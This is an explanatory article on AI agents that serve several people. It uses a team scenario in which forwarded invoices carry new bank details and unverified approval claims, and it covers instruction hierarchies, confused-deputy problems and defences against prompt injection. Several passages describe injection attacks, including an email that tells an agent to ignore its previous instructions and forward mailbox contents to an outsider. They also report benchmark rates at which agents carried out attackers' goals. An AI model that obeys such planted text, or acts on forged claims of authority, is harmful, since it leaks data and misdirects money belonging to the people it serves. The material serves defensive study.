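# How AI agents that serve several people handle conflicting instructions and content of mixed origin

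## What changes when one AI agent serves several people?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, sending email, running code or making payments. Developers have built most agents to serve one person at a time. Such an agent keeps that person's files and history, follows their instructions and uses their accounts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption. They reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the assumption fails because families, friends or colleagues share an assistant meant for one person. The assistant may show one user's stored data to another, enable sensitive guesses about people who have never used it, or mistake a bystander's speech for its owner's. The review included only studies with an identifiable risk, so it is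 a good guide to the kinds of problems that occur but can't show how common they are.

### Maya, Tom and Orla

Suppose a company gives one assistant to a project team. Maya owns the project's budget. She also uses the assistant to work on a private salary plan, so it can open that plan. Tom, an engineer, owns the code. Orla, who works for a supplier, can email the assistant but has no authority to give it instructions. Tom forwards the assistant an invoice from Orla that lists new bank details, and writes above it that Maya has approved the payment.

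Whether the assistant should pay depends first on whose instruction counts. Tom can direct work on the code, but Maya controls the money, and the assistant has only Tom's word that she agreed. It can't tell from his message whether he is right, misread a nod in a meeting, or is lying.

The invoice also supplies the account number needed for the payment. If the assistant copies it, Orla (or somebody writing in Orla's name) has decided where Maya's money goes without giving an instruction.

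The assistant also has to decide how much its answer may reveal to Tom. Suppose it checks the budget, finds that planned raises have used up what was left, and declines his request. Saying that there is no money until the salary changes go through would be accurate and helpful, but it would also tell Tom about a plan that Maya has kept from him. A refusal without a reason would reveal less, though perhaps still something.

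Maya and Tom are both *principals*, people the agent acts for and whose instructions have authority over it. An organisation can also be a principal, as the company is here. Orla is a *third party*, someone whose content reaches the agent but who has no authority to instruct it. A principal's authority may be limited, and Tom's does not cover the budget. Chen and colleagues also use the word "non-user" for a person who never operates the assistant but is still drawn into its use. The colleagues whose pay appears in Maya's plan are non-users, because they send the assistant nothing but could be harmed if it discloses their pay.

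### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same simple cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. All this text together is the *context*, which the model reads before it produces its next output.
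2. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as "open this file".
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software runs it.
4. The software appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a reply instead of another request.

When the user writes again, the earlier messages and tool calls go back in with the new message, so the context keeps growing.

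For Tom's request, the context starts with the developer's instructions, Tom's message and the invoice. The model outputs a request to open the budget folder. The software opens it and adds the contents to the context, which may include the salary plan if Maya keeps it in the same folder. Orla's bank details, Tom's claim and Maya's salaries are then all part of one text, and any of them can affect any later step the model takes.

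The model, however, only requests tool calls, and the surrounding application executes or rejects them, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Ordinary software can therefore intervene between request and execution, and many defences against misuse of agents work at that point.

The moment matters most for *consequential actions*, tool calls with an effect that matters outside the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, asks for extra care with tool calls whose side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Paying Orla is a consequential action, but opening the budget folder is not, at least not by itself. The reply to Tom is harder to classify. In a single-user agent, the final reply goes to the person who owns the data, so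 a designer can treat it as harmless. When two people share the agent, a reply to one can disclose the other's secrets, so it deserves the same scrutiny as an outgoing email.

### One "user" role for everyone

The context is one long text divided into messages, each with a role that determines how much authority its instructions have. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks system messages (from OpenAI) above developer messages (from whoever built the application), and developer messages above user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

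This ranking does not distinguish one user from another. The specification defines the user role as holding whatever end users write and as "a catch-all" for other material that the model should see. Developers use it for both. According to Bolin, Codex puts a note about the working directory and the command shell into a user message before the person has typed anything.

When instructions in two messages at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. This makes sense for one person, since people change their minds and usually mean their latest instruction, but it can cause trouble when several people share a level. Suppose Maya writes on Monday that no supplier payment goes out without her sign-off, and Tom writes on Tuesday that the assistant should pay Orla at once. If both messages are in the user role of one conversation, a literal reading of the rule lets Tom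 cancel Maya's instruction because his message came later. The developer can fix this case with a higher-ranking message stating that only Maya approves payments, but the assistant must then be able to tell which messages are Maya's.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible message formats. The ordinary format has the roles system, user and assistant. A native multi-user format would give each user a separate role, such as userA and userB. The third format, which people use in practice, puts everyone's messages one after another in the single user role, with a name in front of each. The researchers had to use this format because none of the interfaces they tested offered separate roles for several end users. The name is text like the rest of the message, so "Maya: approved" can reach the model as the same characters whether software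 entered it after checking Maya's login or Tom typed it.

Training follows the format. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example conversations by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the whole context and $y_t$ is the next piece of the one reply that the example gives as correct. A later stage usually trains a reward model, which assigns a single number $r(x,y)$ to each reply and learns to score the replies that human raters preferred above the ones they rejected. Neither expression has a subscript for the person. If a reply would please Tom and harm Maya, the training signal has one slot in which to record the fact.

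Yang and colleagues set beside this what a shared agent would have to solve:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a; C_i, p_i) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi).$$

Here $a$ is an action, and $U_i$ measures how well it serves person $i$, who has private information $C_i$ and a level of authority $p_i$. The weight $w_i$ is a priority that somebody outside the model sets. $C^{\text{share}}$ is the shared information the agent may see, $\Pi$ is an explicit policy, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions the policy allows. The policy rules out any action that satisfies a lower-authority request at the expense of a conflicting higher-authority one, and any action that reveals $C_i$ to people the policy does not authorise to see it. Paying Orla scores well on Tom's $U_i$, but if Maya has not approved the payment, it should fall outside $\mathcal{F}$, and Tom's score is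 then irrelevant. The formula takes the weights and the policy as given, although much of the difficulty is in setting them.

The argument from the missing subscript uses the shape of the data and the training objective to conclude that models have no explicit representation of each user. It does not show that a trained model cannot keep people apart. A model can follow which character in a novel said what, and the strongest models in the same researchers' tests usually picked the right requests from a labelled list. But models do this using names and phrasing in the text, which anyone who writes into the context can imitate.

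### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The best-known way to exploit this is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in content the agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, from an attacker, contains an instruction to ignore the agent's previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The user did nothing wrong, and the attacker only had to send an email that the agent would read. Orla's invoice could carry such an instruction in its small print.

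Older software had a similar weakness, and engineers largely dealt with it by keeping instructions and data apart. Processors can mark regions of memory as data that must never run as code, and databases accept commands and user input through separate channels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, explains that this remedy does not carry over to language models because they process trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Role markers are the nearest substitute for that separation, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when the marker indicates a different speaker.

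Even if the assistant never mistook a document for an instruction, Orla's bank details would still be in the invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that hostile data can do damage as an argument to a tool call, even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. Tom's message is an instruction from a real principal, so an assistant immune to prompt injection might well act on it and pay.

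This second kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, collected statistics on its own use. To let the compiler save them, the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

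Hardy remarks that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. He rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere, and a list of forbidden names would need an update with every new sensitive file. He argues that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and cannot specify which it is using for a given write. The engineers tried a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would supply a token for the output file with the request, and a user without a token for the billing file could not have supplied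 one.

The shared assistant is in the compiler's position. It has access to Maya's budget because Maya needs it, and to the code because Tom does. When Tom asks for a payment, the bank's interface checks that the assistant's credentials are valid, but not whether Tom could have made the payment himself. Tom may be acting honestly. If a fraudster fooled him with a fake invoice, the fraudster has reached Maya's money through two deputies, first Tom and then the assistant.

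### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers separate two properties that a sentence like "keep the data safe" runs together. *Integrity* concerns what may influence an action. *Confidentiality* concerns who may learn something. A piece of content can rank high on one and low on the other, as the assistant's files show:

| Content | May it influence a payment from the budget? | May Tom learn it? |
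|---|---|---|
| The spending limit that Maya has shared with the team | Yes | Yes |
| Maya's salary plan | Yes | No |
| Orla's invoice, which Tom forwarded | Not on its own | Yes |
| A rival supplier's quote, sent to Maya in confidence | Not on its own | No |

The salary plan is as trustworthy as anything the assistant holds, but Tom is not allowed to see it. Tom has already read the invoice, so the only danger is what it might cause. A single label such as "sensitive" could apply to both files but wouldn't protect either properly, so designers give data one label for who may see it and another for how far it can be trusted. Software checks both labels before an action goes ahead.

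The two failures can occur together or separately. In the email example, a breach of integrity (the attacker's sentence steers the agent) leads to a breach of confidentiality (the mailbox leaks). If the assistant pays a false account, it breaches integrity but reveals no secret. Mentioning the raises in an honest answer to Tom's question about the budget breaches only confidentiality. Nobody has manipulated the assistant in that case, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch the leak.

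### Defences that trust the user

Most work on agent security assumes the attacker is an outsider. Costa and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that user messages are trusted and public, and that the adversary tampers with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. This is reasonable with a single user, because people who deceive their own assistant mostly harm themselves, and they cannot steal their own secrets.

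The assumption that user messages are both trusted and public fails on both counts when Maya and Tom share an assistant. If user messages are trusted, the system fully trusts Tom's statement about Maya's approval, along with Orla's bank details if he pastes them into his message instead of attaching the invoice. If user messages are public, so is anything Maya has told the assistant about salaries, and no check prevents Tom from seeing it. The method can support something better, since its confidentiality labels can list the individual people allowed to read a document. But messages from Maya and Tom need to enter the system with different labels.

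*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further by proposing a protection that would block a forbidden action whatever its cause, although its attack analysis concentrates on outsiders. A policy that barred Tom from spending the budget would therefore stop him too. But an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets that policy. Tom is an authorised user, so he could give himself permission to spend Maya's money unless somebody has already decided what each user can authorise.

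## Whose instruction should the agent follow when its principals disagree?

Somebody has to decide beforehand what Maya and Tom may each authorise, and there are several defensible ways to do it. Suppose they give the assistant opposite orders on the same afternoon. Maya orders a code freeze, so no new version of the product can go live, because the next version will raise the hosting bill and she has little budget left. Tom orders the assistant to release that version today because it closes a security hole. Both have good reasons, and the assistant is able to carry out either order.

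### Four rules

*Rank* gives the decision to whoever has the higher authority. It is quick and predictable. Yang and colleagues test an easy case in which a chief executive halts development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and post about it on a personal blog. Few people would want an assistant to look for a compromise there. If Maya is senior to Tom, rank leads to a freeze, even if she has never heard of the security hole. Customers then stay exposed so that the company can save money on hosting.

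Rank also cannot settle a disagreement between equals, who are common in project teams. In the fictional company Yang and colleagues created for their tests, chief executives rank 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale and interns rank 1, but a product manager and a team lead both rank 6. The researchers describe this ranking as a benchmark setting, not a recommendation. They argue that real-world authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

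*Ownership* lets each person decide on what is theirs. Maya can't rewrite Tom's code, even if she is more senior, and Tom can't spend her budget. The rule follows the company's existing division of work, and it usually leaves the decision to the person who knows the matter and answers for it. It should settle most everyday requests, since most affect only one person's area. Here the code is Tom's, so the assistant releases the new version. But the release is charged to Maya's budget, so Tom has spent money that the rule would have stopped him from spending if he had asked for it directly. The release seems to belong to both of them, since it affects both areas, but in that case ownership can't settle their dispute.

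*Aggregation* picks the action with the highest weighted sum of everyone's interests. Unlike the other rules, it takes account of how much each person cares, and it can find an option that nobody ordered. Suppose the assistant could release the security fix alone, which would hardly affect the bill. If Maya and Tom each spread 100 points over the possible outcomes, the (invented) numbers might be these:

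| | Freeze everything | Release only the fix | Release everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Sum | 55 | 90 | 55 |

The fix wins easily, and both people get nearly what they wanted. But adding up points ignores whose budget it is. If five more engineers each gained 15 points from a full release, their 75 points would outweigh Maya's 55, and they could outvote her on how to spend her own budget. The assistant also has to get the points from somewhere, most obviously from Maya and Tom themselves.

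*Consent* means stopping to ask the people affected. It suits actions that are hard to undo, and the assistant doesn't have to guess how much anybody cares. Maya might well agree to the release as soon as she hears about the security hole. But waiting favors one side. If Maya is on a long flight, the assistant holds the release until she lands, so she gets her freeze although nobody decided that she should. Anyone whose consent the assistant needs can block an action by not replying. Asking can also do harm, since asking Tom whether he would accept a freeze "until the raises go through" tells him about the salary plan.

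### One formula with different settings

The constrained formula that Yang and colleagues propose can express all four rules. For two people it becomes

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}}\; w_M U_M(a) + w_T U_T(a).$$

As before, $U_M$ and $U_T$ measure how well the action $a$ serves Maya and Tom, as the points in the table do, and $w_M$ and $w_T$ are their weights. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that the policy's precedence and access rules allow.

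Equal weighting is the case $w_M = w_T$, in which the assistant releases only the fix. Rank appears when Maya's weight is so large that Tom's points cannot change the result. A freeze scores $55w_M$ and the fix scores $45w_M + 45w_T$, so the freeze wins once $10w_M > 45w_T$, that is, once Maya's weight is more than four and a half times Tom's. In general the condition is

$$w_M\,\delta > w_T\,R,$$

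where $\delta$ is the smallest difference between outcomes that matters to Maya and $R$ is the largest difference that any outcome could make to Tom. If Maya's preferences can be as slight as you like, no finite weight is always enough. The limiting case is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which Tom's score counts only when Maya is indifferent, as the second letter of a word counts in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

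Yang and colleagues implement rank as a hard precedence rule in $\mathcal{F}$. In the example, the drawback is that the assistant never considers the compromise. Releasing the fix would serve Tom's request against Maya's order, so the rule removes that option before scoring.

Ownership and consent also belong in $\mathcal{F}$. In one of the researchers' tests, the assistant guards a sensitive resource, such as a salary database, and a list names who may see it, regardless of rank. A designer could write a similar list for actions, so that a release needs Tom's approval and extra spending needs Maya's. To add consent, the designer could permit certain actions only after the people affected have agreed, and always permit the agent to ask them. In another test, the assistant schedules a meeting and gives everyone's interests equal weight, but the time has to suit all the required attendees.

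Yang and colleagues set the weights, utilities and permitted actions in these tests themselves, so they tested whether a model complies with a policy it has been given. They did not test whether it could work out a fair one.

Since the formula applies its constraints before it adds anything up, a designer can combine the rules. Ownership would determine which actions are open to each person, and actions that affect two people's areas would require their consent. Rank would apply only when the owners can't agree or one of them can't be reached in time. The agent would then use a sum to choose among the remaining actions, none of which could take Maya's budget from her.

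### Why a sum rewards exaggeration

In the table, Maya and Tom report their points honestly. If Tom knows how the assistant decides, he can do better by claiming that the full release is worth 100 points to him and the fix alone is worth nothing. The totals become 55 for the freeze, 45 for the fix and 100 for the full release. Tom then gets the full release, which he really values at 55, instead of the fix, which he values at 45. The cap of 100 points per person doesn't prevent this. If Maya also exaggerates and gives all 100 of her points to the freeze, the freeze and the full release tie at 100 and the fix scores zero, although it had the highest total when both were honest.

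Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that this problem is general. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a robot acts for a person without initially knowing what the person wants, and learns it from what the person does. A single person shares the robot's goal and so has every reason to teach it well. But when the robot serves several people, it maximises their total benefit while each person cares about their own part, so one of them can gain by misleading it.

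The researchers apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A procedure is *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem implies that a deterministic procedure can be straightforward only if it limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person choose the outcome. His 1978 theorem shows that adding chance hardly helps, because a straightforward procedure that uses chance must be a mixture of procedures of much the same two kinds. For instance, the assistant could toss a coin to decide whether Maya or Tom gets their way, but that rules out a compromise.

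The exception for two outcomes is of limited use. If the fix could not be separated, the assistant would have to choose between a freeze and a full release. Tom and Maya would then each do best by always reporting the largest value the scale allows. The procedure would be straightforward, but the reports would no longer show how much each of them cares. With only two people, whoever has the larger weight would win every time, so weighting their reports would amount to ranking one person above the other.

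Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues also computed a misleading strategy in a small simulation where a robot infers what two people like by watching them move around a grid. The second person's best route was the honest one when the two people's interests overlapped, but a distorted route served them better when the first person cared only about something worthless to the second. A program found these routes, so they show that misleading the robot can benefit a person, but not that people would do it.

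A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows more clearly how easy such a strategy can be. If the robot averages what it observes, a person can bring the average to their own target by multiplying the target by the number of people and subtracting what the others have shown. Suppose the assistant set the length of a freeze by averaging two requests. Maya asks for ten days and Tom wants six. If Tom asks for $2 \times 6 - 10 = 2$ days, the average is six. The follow-up also discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which learned from the people who talked to it. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages.

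The July 2020 paper avoids the problem by making people act before the robot does. Each person takes $T$ turns choosing among the options and lives with the results, and the robot then makes a single choice for everyone. Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favourite option and $\Delta^*$ the gap between it and their next best. Somebody who picks a non-favourite on more than a fraction $1-\gamma$ of their turns loses more than $(1-\gamma)T\Delta^*$. The most they can gain by misleading the robot is $R^*$, since it chooses only once. So lying that often is a losing strategy whenever

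$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta^*}.$$

For Tom, $R^* = 55$ and $\Delta^* = 10$. He would need more than eleven turns to ensure that he loses more than he gains by misleading the assistant on over half of them ($\gamma = 1/2$). If everyone has enough turns, the assistant can count each person's most frequent choice as their vote and follow the majority or the largest group. Fickinger and colleagues prove that this procedure is safe from manipulation, even though it has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes.

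An office assistant rarely meets this condition. Tom loses nothing by typing "this is urgent", so Gibbard's theorem applies in full. The condition also gets harder to meet the more often the agent acts, because one successful deception then benefits the deceiver many times. Watching people choose their favourites also reveals nothing about their second choices. Maya would always pick the freeze and Tom the full release, so an assistant that only watched them would never discover that both like the fix nearly as much. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people this loss can grow in proportion to the number of decisions, even if everybody is honest. In their more elaborate procedure, the robot refuses to carry out an option the same person has already chosen, which pushes people to reveal their whole ranking. With $M$ options, the best possible total is then at most on the order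 of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times what the robot achieves.

Even if a designer never writes down a weighted sum, the agent may end up using something like one. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording or the people who appear most often. Tom can write both assertively and often. It is safer to let him influence the agent by reporting facts that somebody can check, such as the existence of the security hole, than by how strongly he words his demand.

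### Agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the common law of agency, the long-established law on people who act for others, to AI. It draws mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules. Under the Restatement, two or more people may, as *coprincipals*, appoint one agent to act for them in the same matter, but that provision does not rank the coprincipals. The Restatement also recognises that it can be unclear whom somebody is acting for, and that the same person may have different roles at different points in a dealing.

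An agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within its authority. When an instruction is open to interpretation, the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances it must ask. Kolt notes that a principal who has to answer constant questions gains little from delegating. The agent also owes loyalty, so it may not support an adverse party in a transaction connected with its work or use a principal's confidential information for somebody else's purposes.

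Each of these duties is clear enough when an agent has one principal, but they can conflict when it has two. An agent must tell its principal facts that it knows the principal would want, and Tom would certainly want to know why there is no money. The assistant must also keep Maya's confidences. If Tom and Maya are both principals in their own right, it can't fully satisfy both duties.

In an office, the disagreement may be resolvable because Maya and Tom both act for the company. The company is the principal, and it gives instructions through them, each with limited authority. The dispute over the release then depends on which of them speaks for the company on this matter. This is the ownership rule, with the company assigning ownership, and somebody above them both can settle an overlap. Two flatmates who share an assistant, or two firms that share one in a negotiation, have nobody above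 them to do this.

Kolt acknowledges that the analogy with agency law has limits. The Restatement requires an agent to be a legal person, such as an individual or an organisation. The law's usual tools for keeping agents loyal also rely on human motives. A share of the profits or the threat of a penalty works on someone who wants money, but it may not work on a language model. Agency law can therefore help a designer decide how the assistant should behave, but the designer can't rely on it to ensure that behaviour.

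### The rules that developers publish

Published rules for models mostly settle conflicts by rank. Ranked message roles go back to the *instruction hierarchy*, a training method that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. It teaches a model to prioritize instructions from more privileged sources, so a developer's instruction overrides a user's. Yang and colleagues point out that they instead assign priorities to independent people, not just to channels.

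OpenAI took the same position when it published its first Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a developer who sets up a maths tutor for a schoolchild and tells it to give hints but not the full solution. Since the developer outranks the user, the tutor should give another hint if the pupil demands the answer. The ranking protects the developer's product, and it assumes a single user.

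The current ranking dates from September 2025 and also has a level above system messages and one below user messages. The top level contains root rules, which no message can override. Guidelines, at the bottom, are defaults that even hints from the context can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two revisions after the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries describe small edits and changes on matters such as conversations with teenagers and unsupported premises, and mention no change to the order.

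OpenAI has also decided against letting the model weigh everyone's interests for itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, and says that models should follow the chain of command instead. The problem of exaggeration is one reason to think this sensible, though the document does not give it.

No ranking of roles can put Maya above Tom if both write as users, because the hierarchy bases a message's authority only on its role. Better training on the hierarchy doesn't help, because it only teaches the model to apply the ranking more reliably. The October 2025 message format has fields for a message's role, recipient and content, and for some technical settings, but no field for which user wrote it.

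When two instructions tie, the agent therefore follows the most recent one, so Maya and Tom could keep reversing each other. For a tie between two root rules, OpenAI instead says the model should default to inaction. That would be a more cautious rule for two users as well, although in this case inaction means a freeze.

In September 2025 OpenAI added to the Model Spec that an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, and should prefer reversible steps. A short freeze is easier to undo than a release, which favours holding the release for an hour while the assistant tries to reach Maya. But "agreed with the user" doesn't specify which user's agreement counts when one has agreed and the other has refused.

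The developer could put Maya's messages in the developer role, since the interface lets developers send any sequence of developer and user messages. That would rank her above Tom on everything, including his code. A better method is to state in a developer message that Tom decides on releases, Maya decides on spending above a stated amount, and a named manager decides if the two conflict. The assistant still has to apply those rules correctly. When Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of authenticated users with their authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, one model improved, one got worse, and the other two showed no clear change.

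## When may content supplied by one party change what the agent does?

Maya decides on payments, so her instruction counts, but a message usually contains more than instructions. Suppose Tom's note above the forwarded invoice reads, "Please file this with the release records and pay it today. Maya has approved it." The invoice states an amount, gives Orla's new bank details and asks for payment within ten days. Anything in the note or invoice could change what the assistant does next, but not everything in them should have the same influence.

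### Four kinds of content

Tom owns the code, so he has the authority to have the invoice filed with the release records. The assistant should treat that part of his note as an instruction and carry it out.

The line about paying within ten days is a request from someone without authority. Tom's "pay it today" is also only a request, because his authority doesn't cover the budget. The assistant shouldn't obey either request, but it shouldn't ignore them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats instructions inside a shared email as information. Claude should not follow them directly, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to serve its principals. Here the assistant could tell Maya that Orla wants the money within ten days and that Tom wants it paid today.

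The amount and the bank details are factual claims. An assistant must rely on some outside facts to pay a supplier, so it should consider what would happen if the claim were false. A wrong invoice number causes a filing error, while a wrong account number can send money to an attacker without any injected instruction, as *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that keep data between requests, also points out. The assistant should compare the new details with the old ones and have somebody confirm the change by calling Orla on a phone number the company already had.

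"Maya has approved it" is a statement of fact, like the bank details, but it is also a claim about authority. If it is true, the payment Tom wants is authorised. That makes it very useful to a fraudster, and it is easy to write. The assistant should treat it as a reason to look for Maya's approval, not as the approval itself. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude. If text in a user's message claims to come from Anthropic or from the business deploying Claude, and Claude can't verify that, it should give the text only the trust it gives the user. By that rule, Tom's report of Maya's approval can't authorise the payment, because Tom has no authority over payments.

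Anthropic is less strict when the unverified text asks for more caution. If a message claiming to be from the business tells Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, since it would do so even if the user asked. By this reasoning, the assistant could hold the payment if Tom wrote that Maya wanted it held. But caution can do harm in an office. A held payment can incur a late fee, and someone with a grudge against Orla could try to get all her invoices held.

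Wording is a poor guide to these differences. "Pay this invoice" is an instruction if Maya writes it and a request if Orla does. The sentence "your assistant normally pays these on receipt" contains no command but is meant to get the invoice paid. Software that looked for commands would flag Orla's ordinary payment terms and miss that sentence.

### The case for never letting data act as instructions

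A designer could avoid these judgements with a flat rule that nothing in a document or an outsider's email ever acts as an instruction. The rule's great advantage is that nobody has to recognise a lie. A model that judges emails on their merits has to be right every time, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past both markers placed around untrusted text and detectors that search it for instructions, and conjectures that they will always defeat any separation of instructions from untrusted text that depends on the model.

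Instead of relying on retraining the model, developers can have separate software enforce a policy that outside content cannot loosen. People can inspect such a policy in advance and tighten it without accidentally allowing something it used to forbid, which nobody can guarantee when retraining a model.

Costa and colleagues describe a rule that the *planner*, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call, may not take a consequential action once untrusted text is in the context. The rule applies to Orla's email whether or not Orla is honest.

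How much this costs depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final reply, solves it whatever the data turn out to contain. If $S(d)$ is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are $d$, and $D$ is the set of possible data, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Forwarding Orla's latest email to Maya is data independent because the assistant can choose every step before reading the email. Nothing Orla writes can change those steps, and isolating the email's content doesn't make the assistant less useful for this task. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent because the assistant can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

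### Ignoring true reports along with false ones

Much of the work people want to delegate depends on data in this way. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the usual division between instructions and data misses what matters in such work. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the department head really did approve the refund, and deciding whether the sentence is an instruction doesn't settle that. A defence that cuts the agent off from the email's content makes it ignore the approval whether or not it is real. Similarly, Maya may well have approved Orla's invoice in the corridor, in which case an assistant that disregards Tom's report leaves a legitimate bill unpaid.

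Independent tests suggest that this loss is large. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it goes and meets at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that tells customers to log in first. With no defence, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and carried out the attacker's goal in 38% of the attack tests. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. A detector that screened incoming text for injections also reduced GPT-4o to zero completed tasks, because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

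These results somewhat exaggerate the dilemma. Every task required a change of plan, so a system with a fixed plan was bound to do badly. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask had scored much lower. So the agents had to either act on a third party's instruction or ignore it, although a real assistant could often ask the user.

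A harder problem for any rule based on origin is that useful and useless instructions can come from the same place. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) took 89 command-line tasks for agents, removed a necessary detail from the user's request, and put it in a file or other output that the agent would naturally read, next to an unrelated directive. An agent's score is its success rate after seeing the useful detail, multiplied by the rate at which it ignores the irrelevant directive. GPT-5.5 scored 23%, because it succeeded with the detail 85% of the time but ignored the irrelevant directive only 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, with rates of 77% and 94%. When Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against prompt injection, reducing obedience to the irrelevant directive often made the agents ignore the useful detail too.

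The distractions were harmless errands like creating an extra file, so the test measured whether an agent could tell good directives from bad ones, not whether it could resist a determined attacker. Relevance to the task was enough to distinguish them in this test, but it won't protect Maya's budget, because a false account number is as relevant to paying an invoice as a true one.

### Contextual integrity

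Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want the agent to ask whether an action suits its setting, and they take their test from a theory of privacy. *Contextual integrity*, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which it occurs. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes a flow by five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to actions in general by treating an action as a flow that runs from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. For the payment to Orla, the parameters are:

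| Parameter | What it covers | The payment to Orla |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | Tom, passing on a message from Orla or from somebody using her name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | Whoever holds the new bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | Maya, who answers for the budget, and the company |
| Information type | What data or action the request concerns | A payment to an account the company has not used before |
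| Transmission principle | The authority or condition that permits the action | Maya's approval, which Tom reports |

The norm is presumably that the company pays a bill if the budget's owner has approved it and the money will go to the supplier. Two entries in the table are unknown, who holds the account and whether Maya approved the invoice, so the payment may not meet this norm. Confirming Maya's approval wouldn't settle who holds the account, since she could have approved an invoice that still had the old bank details on it. The assistant can file the invoice at once, even though that request arrived in the same message, because filing has a different type and transmission principle.

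After filling in the parameters, the agent still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. Under Nissenbaum's theory, people can question a norm by considering the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. If Orla's firm would collapse without the money today, somebody might argue that the assistant should waive Maya's sign-off. An attacker can therefore argue for an exception instead of lying about an approval. Most companies would probably not want an assistant to make such exceptions on its own.

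A designer can use the theory to find the facts on which an action depends, so that the system can check only those. The theory doesn't supply the company's norms or show whether anyone's account is true.

### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version states that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains the usual prompt-injection wording, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

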